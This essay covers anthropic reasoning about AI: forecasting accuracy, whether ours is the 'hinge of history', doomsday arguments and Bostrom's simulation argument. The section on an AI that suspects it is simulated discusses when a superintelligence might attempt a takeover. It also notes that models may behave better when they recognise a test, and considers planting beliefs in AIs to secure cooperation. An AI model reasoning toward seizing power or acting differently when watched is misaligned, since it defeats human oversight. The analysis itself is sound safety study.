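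Forecasters with this kind of evidence have still tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Gott's rule would have given a solution that soon about a 2.5 percent chance, at the edge of its 95 percent range.

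But not every forecast was too slow. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is close to her January forecast.

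We can still start from the age of the field when weighing this evidence. Suppose that what we now know about AI is ten times more likely if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't. Gott's 12.5 percent then becomes 59 percent, and the 2.6 percent from Davidson's calendar-year prior becomes 21 percent. If it is a hundred times more likely, they become 93 and 73 percent.

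## Whether our century could be unusually important

Some people distrust forecasts of powerful AI because, if the forecasts are right, we happen to live at the turning point of human history, which seems too great a coincidence. This argument assumes that we live at a typical time. According to *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019), researchers in cosmology and astrobiology also use this assumption, often without explaining what it means.

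### A hundred years out of 300,000

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer disputes the view that AI will soon transform civilization. He supposes that our species will last 300,000 years in all. A 100-year life covers about 0.03 percent of that (he mistakenly writes 0.33 percent), so he argues that anyone who claims to be living through the most important part needs extraordinary evidence.

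Scott Alexander replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right percentage depends on the kind of event. Asteroids are equally likely to strike in any century, so 0.03 percent is about right for the largest strike in human history. The greatest playwright could be anyone, so the figure is about 7 percent, the share of all people born so far who are alive now. Inventions depend on technological progress, and about 20 percent of all economic growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, has happened since deBoer was born. Alexander guesses that the greatest technological advance so far had about a 15 percent chance of falling in that period. Since there have been two changes of the largest kind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he puts the chance of another in our lifetimes at about 30 percent.

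These percentages are shares of history up to now. Alexander admits that people alive today could be a far smaller share of everyone who will ever live, and that he doesn't know how to allow for that.

### MacAskill's hinge of history

Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because humanity could destroy itself in the next few centuries or survive and spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes this claim testable by defining a person's influence as the expected good they could do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or leave it to later generations. Money invested at 5 percent a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years.

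In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", William MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. The claim could be true if we are passing through a brief period of high extinction risk. It could also be true if the first superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, will fix the values that govern the rest of the future.

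MacAskill takes his prior from SSA. If n people ever live, your chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With 100 trillion people still to come, your chance of being in the top million is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1 percent of the stars in our galaxy, that chance could be one in a million trillion.

It can be reasonable to believe something that had a tiny prior probability. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them out, the exact order you see had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you still believe you saw it. But if the cards come out in perfect order by suit and number, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks our apparent importance is like the perfect order because it has a good alternative explanation, which is that people are bad at judging how much their own time matters. He quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, who urged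 his ruler to unite China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

### Starting from one in a million

Suppose your prior that ours is the most influential century is one in a million, a figure MacAskill considered in an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* To reach even odds, you need evidence about a million times more likely if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about a million. MacAskill estimates that a well-run randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. You would need 13 such trials, independent and pointing the same way, to reach a million. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive", and you would need three independent pieces of evidence that strong.

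Suppose the prior probability that ours is the most influential century is one in a million. Even if the most influential century were certain to look like it, you could reach even odds only if no more than one in a million other centuries also looked like it. MacAskill suggests a rate of about one in a hundred, since people could have believed they were at the hinge of history during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which raises the probability from one in a million to only one in 10,000.

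But this calculation reduces our evidence to the fact that our time seems important. Nobody in the Reformation could point to nuclear weapons or to an economy that doubles every 20 years. A ratio of a million isn't rare, either. Alexander notes that a baby has only a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be almost certain of having been born there. Nobody has a good estimate of how often evidence as specific as ours would mislead people, which is what matters here.

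### What growth already tells us

MacAskill considers today's rapid growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. Even at 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth can therefore last for only a short part of a long history. Influence may well be concentrated in that period too, since a civilization that invents things quickly is more likely to come across a decisive technology.

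Suppose civilization lasts a million centuries, and you think there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential one falls in a period of fast growth. If that period can last at most 100 centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a probability of 0.1 percent. If it can last only ten centuries, the probability is 1 percent. Well-known facts about growth have therefore raised the probability from one in a million by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, before we consider AI. MacAskill's estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said the range felt made-up.

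Growth could also speed up again. In his *most important century* series, Karnofsky points out that the last few hundred years have been more eventful than the previous several million, and argues that AI could make the next few decades more eventful still. A commenter on MacAskill's post calculates that if growth rates rose tenfold, as they have three or four times before, output could grow more in a century than it has in all of human history.

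A participant in the discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* similarly argues that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that already has surprising AI progress than in a random decade. In 2020, MacAskill could fairly object that the case for a decisive century rested on informal arguments instead of data or trends. METR's time horizons now provide a trend, but it is much better evidence about when AI will be able to do certain work than about whether the arrival of such AI will determine the course of later history.

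MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly. If our successors know much more than we do, we should probably leave money to them. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that this argument implies that we are the most influential generation so far, which ought to be just as suspicious under SSA. He adds that past people affected the present partly by shaping later people's values and opportunities, and that MacAskill doesn't make clear which of these effects count as investment rather than direct spending.

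### Priors that favor early times

In a comment on MacAskill's post, the philosopher Toby Ord says that the argument depends mostly on its uniform prior, and that this prior is the wrong choice. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so even if the chance of such an event is the same each century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one.

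Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, Laplace's rule gives this century a 1 in 2,002 chance of containing one. Ord prefers to measure history in lives rather than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone ever born is alive now, which gives a chance of around 5 percent, or 2.5 percent if he starts from a different prior. If our evidence is 20 times more likely in a decisive century than in an ordinary one, someone who started at 5 percent would reach about even odds, while someone who started at one in a million would reach only one in 50,000.

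MacAskill answers that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever would have a 1/2 chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there will be only three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to 3/4, although one of them has to be. Ord replies that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, as extinction does. The missing quarter is then the chance that the event happens to none of the three. He admits, however, that the rule also implies that such an event would almost certainly have happened already, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one.

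Carl Shulman adds that one person's share of influence shrinks as the population grows. If humanity settles the galaxy, each later person will control a tiny fraction of its resources, and some earlier event may already have decided the most important questions.

SSA can't resolve this dispute, because we already know that we live early in any long history. Whether the most influential century is more likely to be one of the first few thousand or one of the millions that follow depends on how history works. SIA doesn't help either, because the number of people is the same whether that century comes early or late. MacAskill, who accepts SIA, agrees that early people are more likely to be influential. He treats this as evidence to add to a uniform prior, while Ord builds it into the prior, so they really disagree about how much difference being early makes.

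### Karnofsky on why every view is strange

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky says that for years he rejected claims about our special importance because they sounded like delusions of grandeur. He now thinks there is a good chance that AI will set off an explosion in productivity by 2100 and that civilization will begin to spread through the galaxy soon afterwards. We would then be living at the start of the galaxy's change from nearly empty to full.

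Karnofsky compares this view with two that sound more sober. The conservative view is that we will settle the galaxy but won't start for another 100,000 years. The two starting dates are less than a pixel apart on a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, so the conservative view also puts us among a tiny and very early fraction of all people. The skeptical view is that we will never settle the galaxy. Karnofsky considers this more than 50 percent likely, but he thinks being nearly sure of it would require strange confidence about technology, human choices or extinction.

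The comparison with the conservative view is his better argument. In a civilization that lasts ten billion years, only one century in 100,000 falls within the first 100,000 years. Anyone who believes we live in one of those early centuries has already accepted a large coincidence, and narrowing those 1,000 centuries down to ours adds only another factor of 1,000 to the improbability.

If humanity never leaves Earth, as the skeptical view holds, our place among humans may be quite ordinary. The only strange thing would be being certain that we will never leave. Someone who accepts SSA could therefore take Karnofsky's argument as a reason to expect that we will never settle the galaxy.

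### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

Mogensen objects that MacAskill builds a vast future into the hypothesis he tests, whereas Parfit thought our time was important because our survival is uncertain. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior for being among the million most influential people should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which is very different from 1 divided by the average N. A 10 percent chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, instead of one in a million trillion.

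Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that humanity ends with us, so under SSA our apparent importance is evidence for an early end. Mogensen's earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice*, develops this idea. It measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them could make to the total value of history. By this measure, people who could have prevented extinction are important even if they never tried.

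Suppose humanity either dies out during the present dangerous period, with 100 billion people ever having lived, or survives it and reaches a total of 100 trillion. Either way, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, and only they are as important as we are. They make up 10 percent of all humans if the future is short and 0.01 percent if it is long. Under SSA, learning that you are one of them therefore favors the short future by 1,000 to 1. If you started out 95 percent confident that humanity would survive, this update would leave you about 98 percent confident that it won't.

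This has the same form as the doomsday argument from birth rank, which Mogensen rejects. He thinks his own argument escapes the objection that defeats the older one, and he reasons as follows:

1. You know that you are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever hypothesis is true. Under SSA, this favors the short future by 1,000 to 1. The extra weight that SIA gives to the larger population cancels it.
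2. If your place and time are occupied on both hypotheses, you must have been born before anyone who exists only if the future is long. The exact number of your birth rank favors the short future no more strongly than that fact does, so learning it adds nothing.
3. Knowing that you are here now doesn't imply that you are important. Your importance is therefore new evidence, and it favors the short future by another factor of 1,000.
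4. SIA can't cancel this second factor, because its extra weight for the larger population has already gone to cancel the first.

### Checking the argument under SSA and SIA

The mistake is in the third step. Once you know that your place and time are occupied on both hypotheses, you know that you are one of the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those are important whether the future is short or long, so your chance of being important is 10 percent either way. Mogensen is right that knowing you are here doesn't imply that you are important, but learning that you are important still doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses. The 0.01 percent chance applies only to someone who could turn out to be one of the trillions born later.

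The table shows the probability of the short future at each stage.

| What you know | SSA | SIA | Mogensen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about your position | 5% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| You are here now | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| You are here now and important | 98% | 5% | 98% |

The order in which you learn these facts does not change the final result. If you first learn that you are important, this favors the short future by 1,000 to 1. Your chance of being any particular one of the 10 billion important people is then the same on both hypotheses, so learning where you are has no further effect. Mogensen needs two factors of 1,000, but the facts give only one. His argument and the birth-rank argument succeed or fail together, since both favor early extinction under SSA and SIA cancels the effect of each.

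Mogensen also considers ways to accept his reasoning without expecting extinction. One is to suppose that our level of risk is normal because the danger never ends. But at a risk of 15 percent per century, the chance of humanity dying out within 3,000 years would be greater than 99 percent. He leans toward the view that we are nearly powerless to affect the long-run future, as the dinosaurs were when the asteroid fell, which would make us no more important than the people who come after us.

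This wouldn't help someone who accepts SSA with all humans in the reference class, because our early birth rank would still count against a long future even if we were powerless. Someone who accepts SIA doesn't need it, since their estimate of extinction hasn't changed.

### What to conclude if we look important

If we seem to be very important people near the start of a vast history, the future may be short, this impression may be mistaken, or we may really be early. This leaves aside the possibility that we live in a simulation.

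SSA favors the explanation that the future will be short. Accepting it would raise the probability of extinction, but would not show whether the cause would be AI, a war or an engineered disease. MacAskill reports that Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of it coming from misaligned superintelligence. If a forecaster raised the risk from every cause in the same proportion, AI's share of the total would stay the same. If AI minds belong to the reference class, futures full of conscious AIs would not count as short, as with the birth-rank argument. A short future also doesn't imply an early date for AGI, since people could die out without building it.

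Our century's apparent importance could be mistaken in several ways, with different implications for AI. AGI may be centuries away, which would lengthen timelines and lower the risk for this century. It may arrive soon but be one of many comparable revolutions. Short timelines could then be right, and only the idea that AI settles humanity's future would be wrong. Or AI may be about to decide humanity's future in a way nobody can influence. Timelines would then be unchanged and the risk could be very high, but this century would not be influential in MacAskill's sense. A low prior that we are influential is therefore not the same as a low prior that AGI will arrive soon, though deBoer treats the two as much the same.

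Under SIA, believing that we are early in a long future gives no reason to change the expected date of AGI or the estimated risk of extinction, so both can still be estimated from the usual evidence about AI. But a long future raises the stakes, because a one percent risk of extinction is a far greater expected loss if trillions of people would otherwise have lived.

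## The simulation argument and AI forecasts

Our century might also look important because somebody is simulating it. If advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of people like us, most people who seem to live just before advanced AI could be simulated. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, developed this idea into an argument with three possible conclusions, only one of which is that we live in a simulation.

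### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom assumes that a computer that simulated a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would have conscious experiences. If this is false, simulated people are not conscious and the argument fails.

He then estimates how much computation simulating human minds would take. A brain performs roughly 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, reproducing every human mind in history would take roughly 10^34 to 10^37 operations. Bostrom's own total is ten times smaller, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second using mechanisms that engineers already understand, so it would need at most about 15 millionths of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators only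 have to fill in what somebody is looking at. Bostrom calls a civilization with such technology posthuman, and a simulation of humanity's whole mental history an ancestor simulation.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. If simulated and original histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

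f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, that one in a thousand of those is interested, and that each interested civilization runs a billion simulations. The product is then 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent. Since N could be enormous, f_sim will be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is extremely small. At least one of these must therefore be true:

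1. Failure: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. Abstention: almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations.
3. Simulation: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Failure includes permanent stagnation and collapse as well as extinction. Abstention is demanding because a few rich enthusiasts could run huge numbers of simulations, so nearly every posthuman civilization would have to lack such people or stop them.

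Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, so he doesn't claim that we probably live in a simulation. He argues that we can't consistently expect our descendants to run many ancestor simulations while being confident that we are not in one. For example, someone who gives failure and abstention a combined probability of 70 percent should think there is at least about a 30 percent chance that we live in a simulation.

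### An indifference principle weaker than SSA

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do". If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and have no information about whether you are one of them, your probability of living in a simulation should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. If 60 percent of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 60 percent chance that you do.

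The doomsday argument needs a stronger assumption than the bland indifference principle, because its reference class includes people in the distant past and future whom you know you are not. The bland principle covers only people you could be, for all you know. For example, you could be in the original 2026 or a simulated one, since people in both see the same date. The principle doesn't imply anything about how likely it is that simulations exist. It follows from both SSA and SIA, and someone can accept it while rejecting the doomsday argument.

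Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, rejects the argument that we must be the original people because any simulations lie in our future. He replies that everyone in the simulations could reason the same way, and almost everyone who did so would be wrong.

### How SSA and SIA divide the three alternatives

SSA and SIA disagree about how likely simulations are to exist. Suppose failure, abstention and simulation each start with a probability of one third, and 200 billion original humans live in every case. In the failure case, nobody else ever exists. In the abstention case, 200 trillion posthuman minds follow. In the simulation case, 200 trillion minds also follow, but 20 trillion of them are simulated people with experiences like ours.

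| Rule | Failure | Abstention | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people with experiences like ours | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, counting all minds | 91% | 0.1% | 9% |
| SIA | 1% | 1% | 98% |

With the narrow reference class, SSA does not change the probabilities, because everyone in the class has our kind of evidence whichever alternative is true. With the broad class, SSA produces a doomsday argument, favoring the alternative in which civilization fails. Everyone has our kind of evidence in that case, compared with about one mind in ten if posthumans run simulations and about one in a thousand if they don't. SIA favors simulation because that alternative contains 101 times as many people in our apparent situation as either of the others.

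The shift under SIA could be far larger. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu draws on interviews with Carl Shulman to consider the hypothesis that civilizations simulate a trillion times as many people like us as would otherwise exist. SIA favors this hypothesis by a trillion to one. Doubting that simulated people would be conscious hardly reduces the shift, since even a small chance that they are gets multiplied by their number. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, but they use this result to answer an SIA argument that the absence of visible alien civilizations means we will fail to spread through space.

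### What progress in AI does to the argument

Ancestor simulations require enormous computing power and conscious machine minds. Bostrom also expects superintelligent AI to help run them by inventing details as needed and repairing inconsistencies. People who think civilizations never reach this level of technology need not worry that we live in a simulation, but progress in AI makes that view harder to defend.

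Bostrom says that if we came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight, failure would become less likely and the other two alternatives more likely. Suppose each alternative starts with a probability of one third, and getting as far as we have with AI is half as likely under failure as under either of the others. The probabilities would then become 20 percent for failure and 40 percent each for abstention and simulation.

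Evidence that powerful AI is near is not evidence that it will be safe, though. Discovering that AI destroys nearly every civilization that builds it would raise the probability of failure. But AI could also kill everyone and then run simulations itself. The forum post *Our Reality* proposes that we live in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal. So the probability that AI destroys humanity differs from the probability that nobody ever simulates us.

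*Our Reality* also suggests that most conscious beings may live close to the arrival of superintelligence in their own simulation. If simulators find this period especially interesting, living in it is some evidence that we are simulated. But about 7 percent of all people born so far are alive now, so even if every simulated person lived in our time, living now would multiply the odds of simulation by only about 14. If simulators cared equally about every period of history, living now would not change the odds at all. Since we know so little about what would interest simulators, this is weak evidence.

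The simulation argument might be stronger for famous people. Bostrom points out that simulators could save effort by simulating only a few important people in full and giving everyone else no conscious experience. The head of an AI company would then have more reason than her employees to suspect that she is in a simulation. But an ordinary life isn't good evidence against being in one, because somebody might simulate a whole world for the sake of a few people in it.

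### Can simulated people trust their evidence?

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom trusts some evidence and ignores the rest without a good reason. Bostrom relies on physics to estimate how much computing a posthuman civilization could do. Yet his indifference principle applies only if we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, so we can't even assume that we have physical hands. It is hard to see how we could know the limits of computation better than we know that we have hands.

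Bostrom answers that we either live in a simulation or we don't. If we don't, our evidence about computers is sound, and the original argument holds. If we do, simulations exist and, he says, the third alternative is true.

Birch had already considered a reply of this kind, and his answer seems right. If we live in a simulation, the real laws of physics could be so restrictive that simulators need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. We would then be simulated even though most people like us are not. In his version of the DNA example, you hear that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It is no longer clear that you should put your chance of being a carrier at 60 percent or more.

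We can't infer how powerful the simulators' computers are from the powerful computers we see around us either, because faking the appearance of a powerful computer takes far fewer resources than building one. Birch's objection still allows the weaker conclusion that failure is true, abstention is true, or we live in a simulation. But it removes Bostrom's reason for giving the last of these any particular minimum probability.

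Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, shows that an argument similar to the simulation argument leads to a conflicting conclusion, that he is a "freak observer" who formed spontaneously. Schwarz develops the comparison in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* Suppose physics predicts that random fluctuations produce far more brains with our experiences than evolution does. By the indifference principle, we are probably such brains. But according to physics, we also live on a planet about 150 million kilometers from a star. That would be false if we were such brains, so anyone who accepts the conclusion loses the reason for believing it.

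Schwarz therefore rejects the indifference principle. He thinks we should give a very low initial probability to any situation in which our senses deceive us, however many deceived people exist. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees that simulated people are badly deceived. He holds that a simulated tree is a real tree made of computation, so most everyday beliefs would be true in a simulation. Schwarz grants that if Chalmers is right, it may be consistent to believe in a simulation on empirical grounds, but he still thinks this belief adds a hidden layer of reality for no good reason.

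Random brains may also be a poor comparison for ancestor simulations. A random brain's beliefs about physics would be accurate only by luck, whereas simulators who wanted to reproduce their own history might copy the physics of their own world. That is a guess about their motives, so it narrows the objection without removing it.

A different kind of objection is that nobody could simulate a universe. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that physical reality includes truths that no algorithm can reproduce, and concludes that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. But Bostrom's argument requires only a simulation good enough to convince the people inside it. Bostrom makes the same reply to another 2025 paper, in which F. Vazza argues from astrophysics that we almost certainly don't live in a simulation.

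### Two calculations of the odds

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, responds to claims such as Elon Musk's that the odds of our living in the original reality are a billion to one against. He combines failure and abstention into a single hypothesis that nobody ever runs such simulations, and gives it a probability of 1/2. On the other hypothesis, there are N simulated realities and one original. The probability that we live in the original is then

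1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)).

With a thousand simulated realities, the probability that we don't live in a simulation is 50.05 percent. The probability that we do stays below one half, however many simulated realities there are.

This is a good answer to Musk but not to Bostrom, who divides his credence evenly among three alternatives and so gives simulation a probability of only about one third. The limit of one half comes from Kipping's choice to start with even odds. He also treats our existence as equally likely on both hypotheses, which anyone who accepts SIA would reject. With a thousand simulated realities, each as populous as the original, the probability of simulation under SIA is 99.8 percent.

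Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, derives a high probability that you live in a simulation while avoiding the problem of untrustworthy evidence. He asks you to suppose that you are not in a simulation, so that what you know about computers is reliable. You then estimate how many simulated people there will be for each original person, counting only those who seem to live on 21st-century Earth. If you think there is a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of 100, the expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds that you live in a simulation must be at least as high as this ratio, which here means at least 10 to 1.

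To see why, compare three possibilities:

- No simulations exist and you are an original person. This gets a weight of 9.
- Simulations exist and you are an original person. This gets a weight of 1, since it is one ninth as likely.
- Simulations exist and you are in one. This gets a weight of 100, since a world with simulations contains 100 simulated people for every original one.

The probability that you live in a simulation is therefore 100/110, or about 91 percent. The argument doesn't assume that simulations will probably exist. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants will run a billion simulations of this century, the expected ratio would still be 1,000.

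The calculation depends on applying the 90 and 10 percent probabilities after supposing that you are an original person. If you apply them before considering who you are, the probability that you live in a simulation is only 0.1 × 100/101, or about 10 percent. If you then learned that you were an original person, you would have to cut the chance of future simulations from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. This is the same kind of pessimistic shift as in the doomsday argument, which Thomas rejects. SIA gives his answer of 91 percent even if you apply the probabilities at the start. So people who disagree about the doomsday argument have reason to disagree about this one too.

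Thomas also needs to assume that we have little other evidence about whether we are in a simulation. According to astronomy, the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless, while most simulated worlds would probably only look that way. If we know that our universe is old and mostly lifeless, we have evidence that we are not in one of those simulations. Thomas tentatively suggests that our evidence may include only how the universe appears.

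### If we start running simulations ourselves

Bostrom and Kipping hold that if humanity began running ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we almost certainly live in one. Thomas shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose the original world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, only the original and the first 100 simulated ones run simulations. Finding that your world runs simulations therefore lowers the odds that it is simulated from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

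Someone who started from Kipping's even odds would move the other way, from about 50 percent to 99 percent, because the discovery would rule out the possibility that nobody ever runs simulations. The effect depends on how likely someone already thought it was that they live in a simulation, so AI capable of simulating conscious people would sharply raise Kipping's estimate but slightly lower that of someone already convinced by Thomas.

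### Helping now or shaping the far future

Many people work on AI safety because a good outcome could benefit astronomical numbers of future people. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this reason is weaker if we might be living in a simulation. Simulating a long galactic future takes far more computation than simulating a few decades, so most simulations are probably short. Trying to shape the far future can succeed only if we are in the original world, while helping people or animals now does some good either way.

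He estimates the value of far-future work relative to near-term work as

T × D ÷ (E/N + F).

T is how much more it matters to influence a typical unit of experience in the far future than one today, and D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence. E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the amount that an average civilization's computers will eventually produce. F is the share of N that goes into simulating planets at about our stage.

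Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000, D is one in a thousand and F is one in a million. E/N may be as small as 10^-30, which is negligible next to F. These values make far-future work about 10 million times more valuable. If there were no simulations, F would be zero and the figure would be about 10^31. The possibility of simulation therefore removes most, but not all, of the advantage of far-future work. With his values for T and D, far-future work would still be about ten times better even if almost all later experience went into such simulations. He admits that these inputs are guesses, and F could be below 10^-15.

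He gets the same ratio from SSA and from a method inspired by Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. In the second method, near-term work gains value because every simulated copy of you also does it. Both methods change how much more we should care about preventing extinction than about helping people today, but not the probability that AI causes extinction.

### The risk of shutdown

Simulators might also end our simulation. In 2003, Bostrom noted that simulating even one posthuman civilization could take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. If there is a one in three chance that we live in a simulation, and half of all simulations end at that point, the chance of shutdown is about 17 percent. That would add a lot to most estimates of the risk around the arrival of advanced AI, but nobody has any evidence that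 half of simulations end then. Simulators could instead limit how much computing power we use, and Bostrom notes that the people in a simulated civilization could continue after it ends.

*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* warns against running ancestor simulations and against physics experiments that test whether we are in one. Simulators may want to learn how original civilizations develop, and a simulation would be less useful for this once its inhabitants had proof of their situation. Bostrom shares this concern about experiments, though he doubts that a good test is possible. He thinks philosophical arguments are safe, because people in an original civilization would come up with them too. Otherwise, he advises living much as we would if we were not in a simulation.

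### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Bostrom thinks these questions may matter more for superintelligent AI, because they could affect what it chooses to do. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes anthropic capture, an idea from his book *Superintelligence*. An AI with easily satisfied goals may think it is quite likely to be in a simulation, and so behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

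Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure it is in a simulation, and expects its simulators to give it everything it wants if it cooperates with humans and nothing if it seizes power. If its goals are modest, cooperating has at least a 90 percent chance of satisfying them, while seizing power works only in the 10 percent case where the world is real. But if it wants as many resources as possible, a real takeover might be worth a billion times more to it than any reward from the simulators, so a 10 percent chance would justify the attempt. Anthropic capture therefore offers little protection against the most ambitious AIs.

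The AI's behavior would also depend on what it thought the simulation was for. *A testable framework for AI alignment* cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might live in a simulation should, other things equal, live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. To avoid such effects, the paper proposes giving AIs the belief that a "Higher-Level Optimizer" created their world to train them. An AI that cooperated only because of this belief might stop cooperating if it became convinced that its world was real.

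An AI can have better grounds than we do for suspecting that its situation is artificial, since its developers do put it in artificial environments. If 99 out of 100 situations like its present one are tests, and it can't tell which, then by the indifference principle there is a 99 percent chance that this one is a test. This reasoning doesn't require any forecast about posthuman civilizations. Current models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. An AI that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its developers learn less from the result. An AI that mistakes real use for a test may also behave better, or it may take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

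## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

Unless we live in a simulation, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought that natural intelligence should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Chalmers later argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably do it before long.

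In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two versions of the argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence. In the first, workable designs can't be very rare if a blind search found one, so engineers will probably find one too. In the second, programmers with enough computing power could simulate natural selection to produce intelligence again.

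Even if the argument from difficulty works, it gives only an upper bound on how hard AI is. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, points out that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern people. How far AI falls below the bound depends on how good engineers are, which we can't learn from the history of life. Someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the argument.

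### Why our own evolution is poor evidence

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. The fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet we have examined closely, does not establish this. If human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every species in Bostrom's imagined survey would still report that intelligence evolved on its planet, just as it would if the rate were one in ten.

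Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it isn't. But we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, however hard it is to evolve. An engineer who reasons that sonar and intelligence must be about equally difficult because both evolved here overlooks this difference.

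The astronomer Daniel Whitmire rejects a similar point about the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that we should judge the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life began. On this view, that probability was higher if life starts easily, so the existence of life here is evidence that it does. But nobody singled out Earth beforehand. We ask about Earth because we live here, and people on any other inhabited planet would ask about theirs.

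### SIA and easy intelligence

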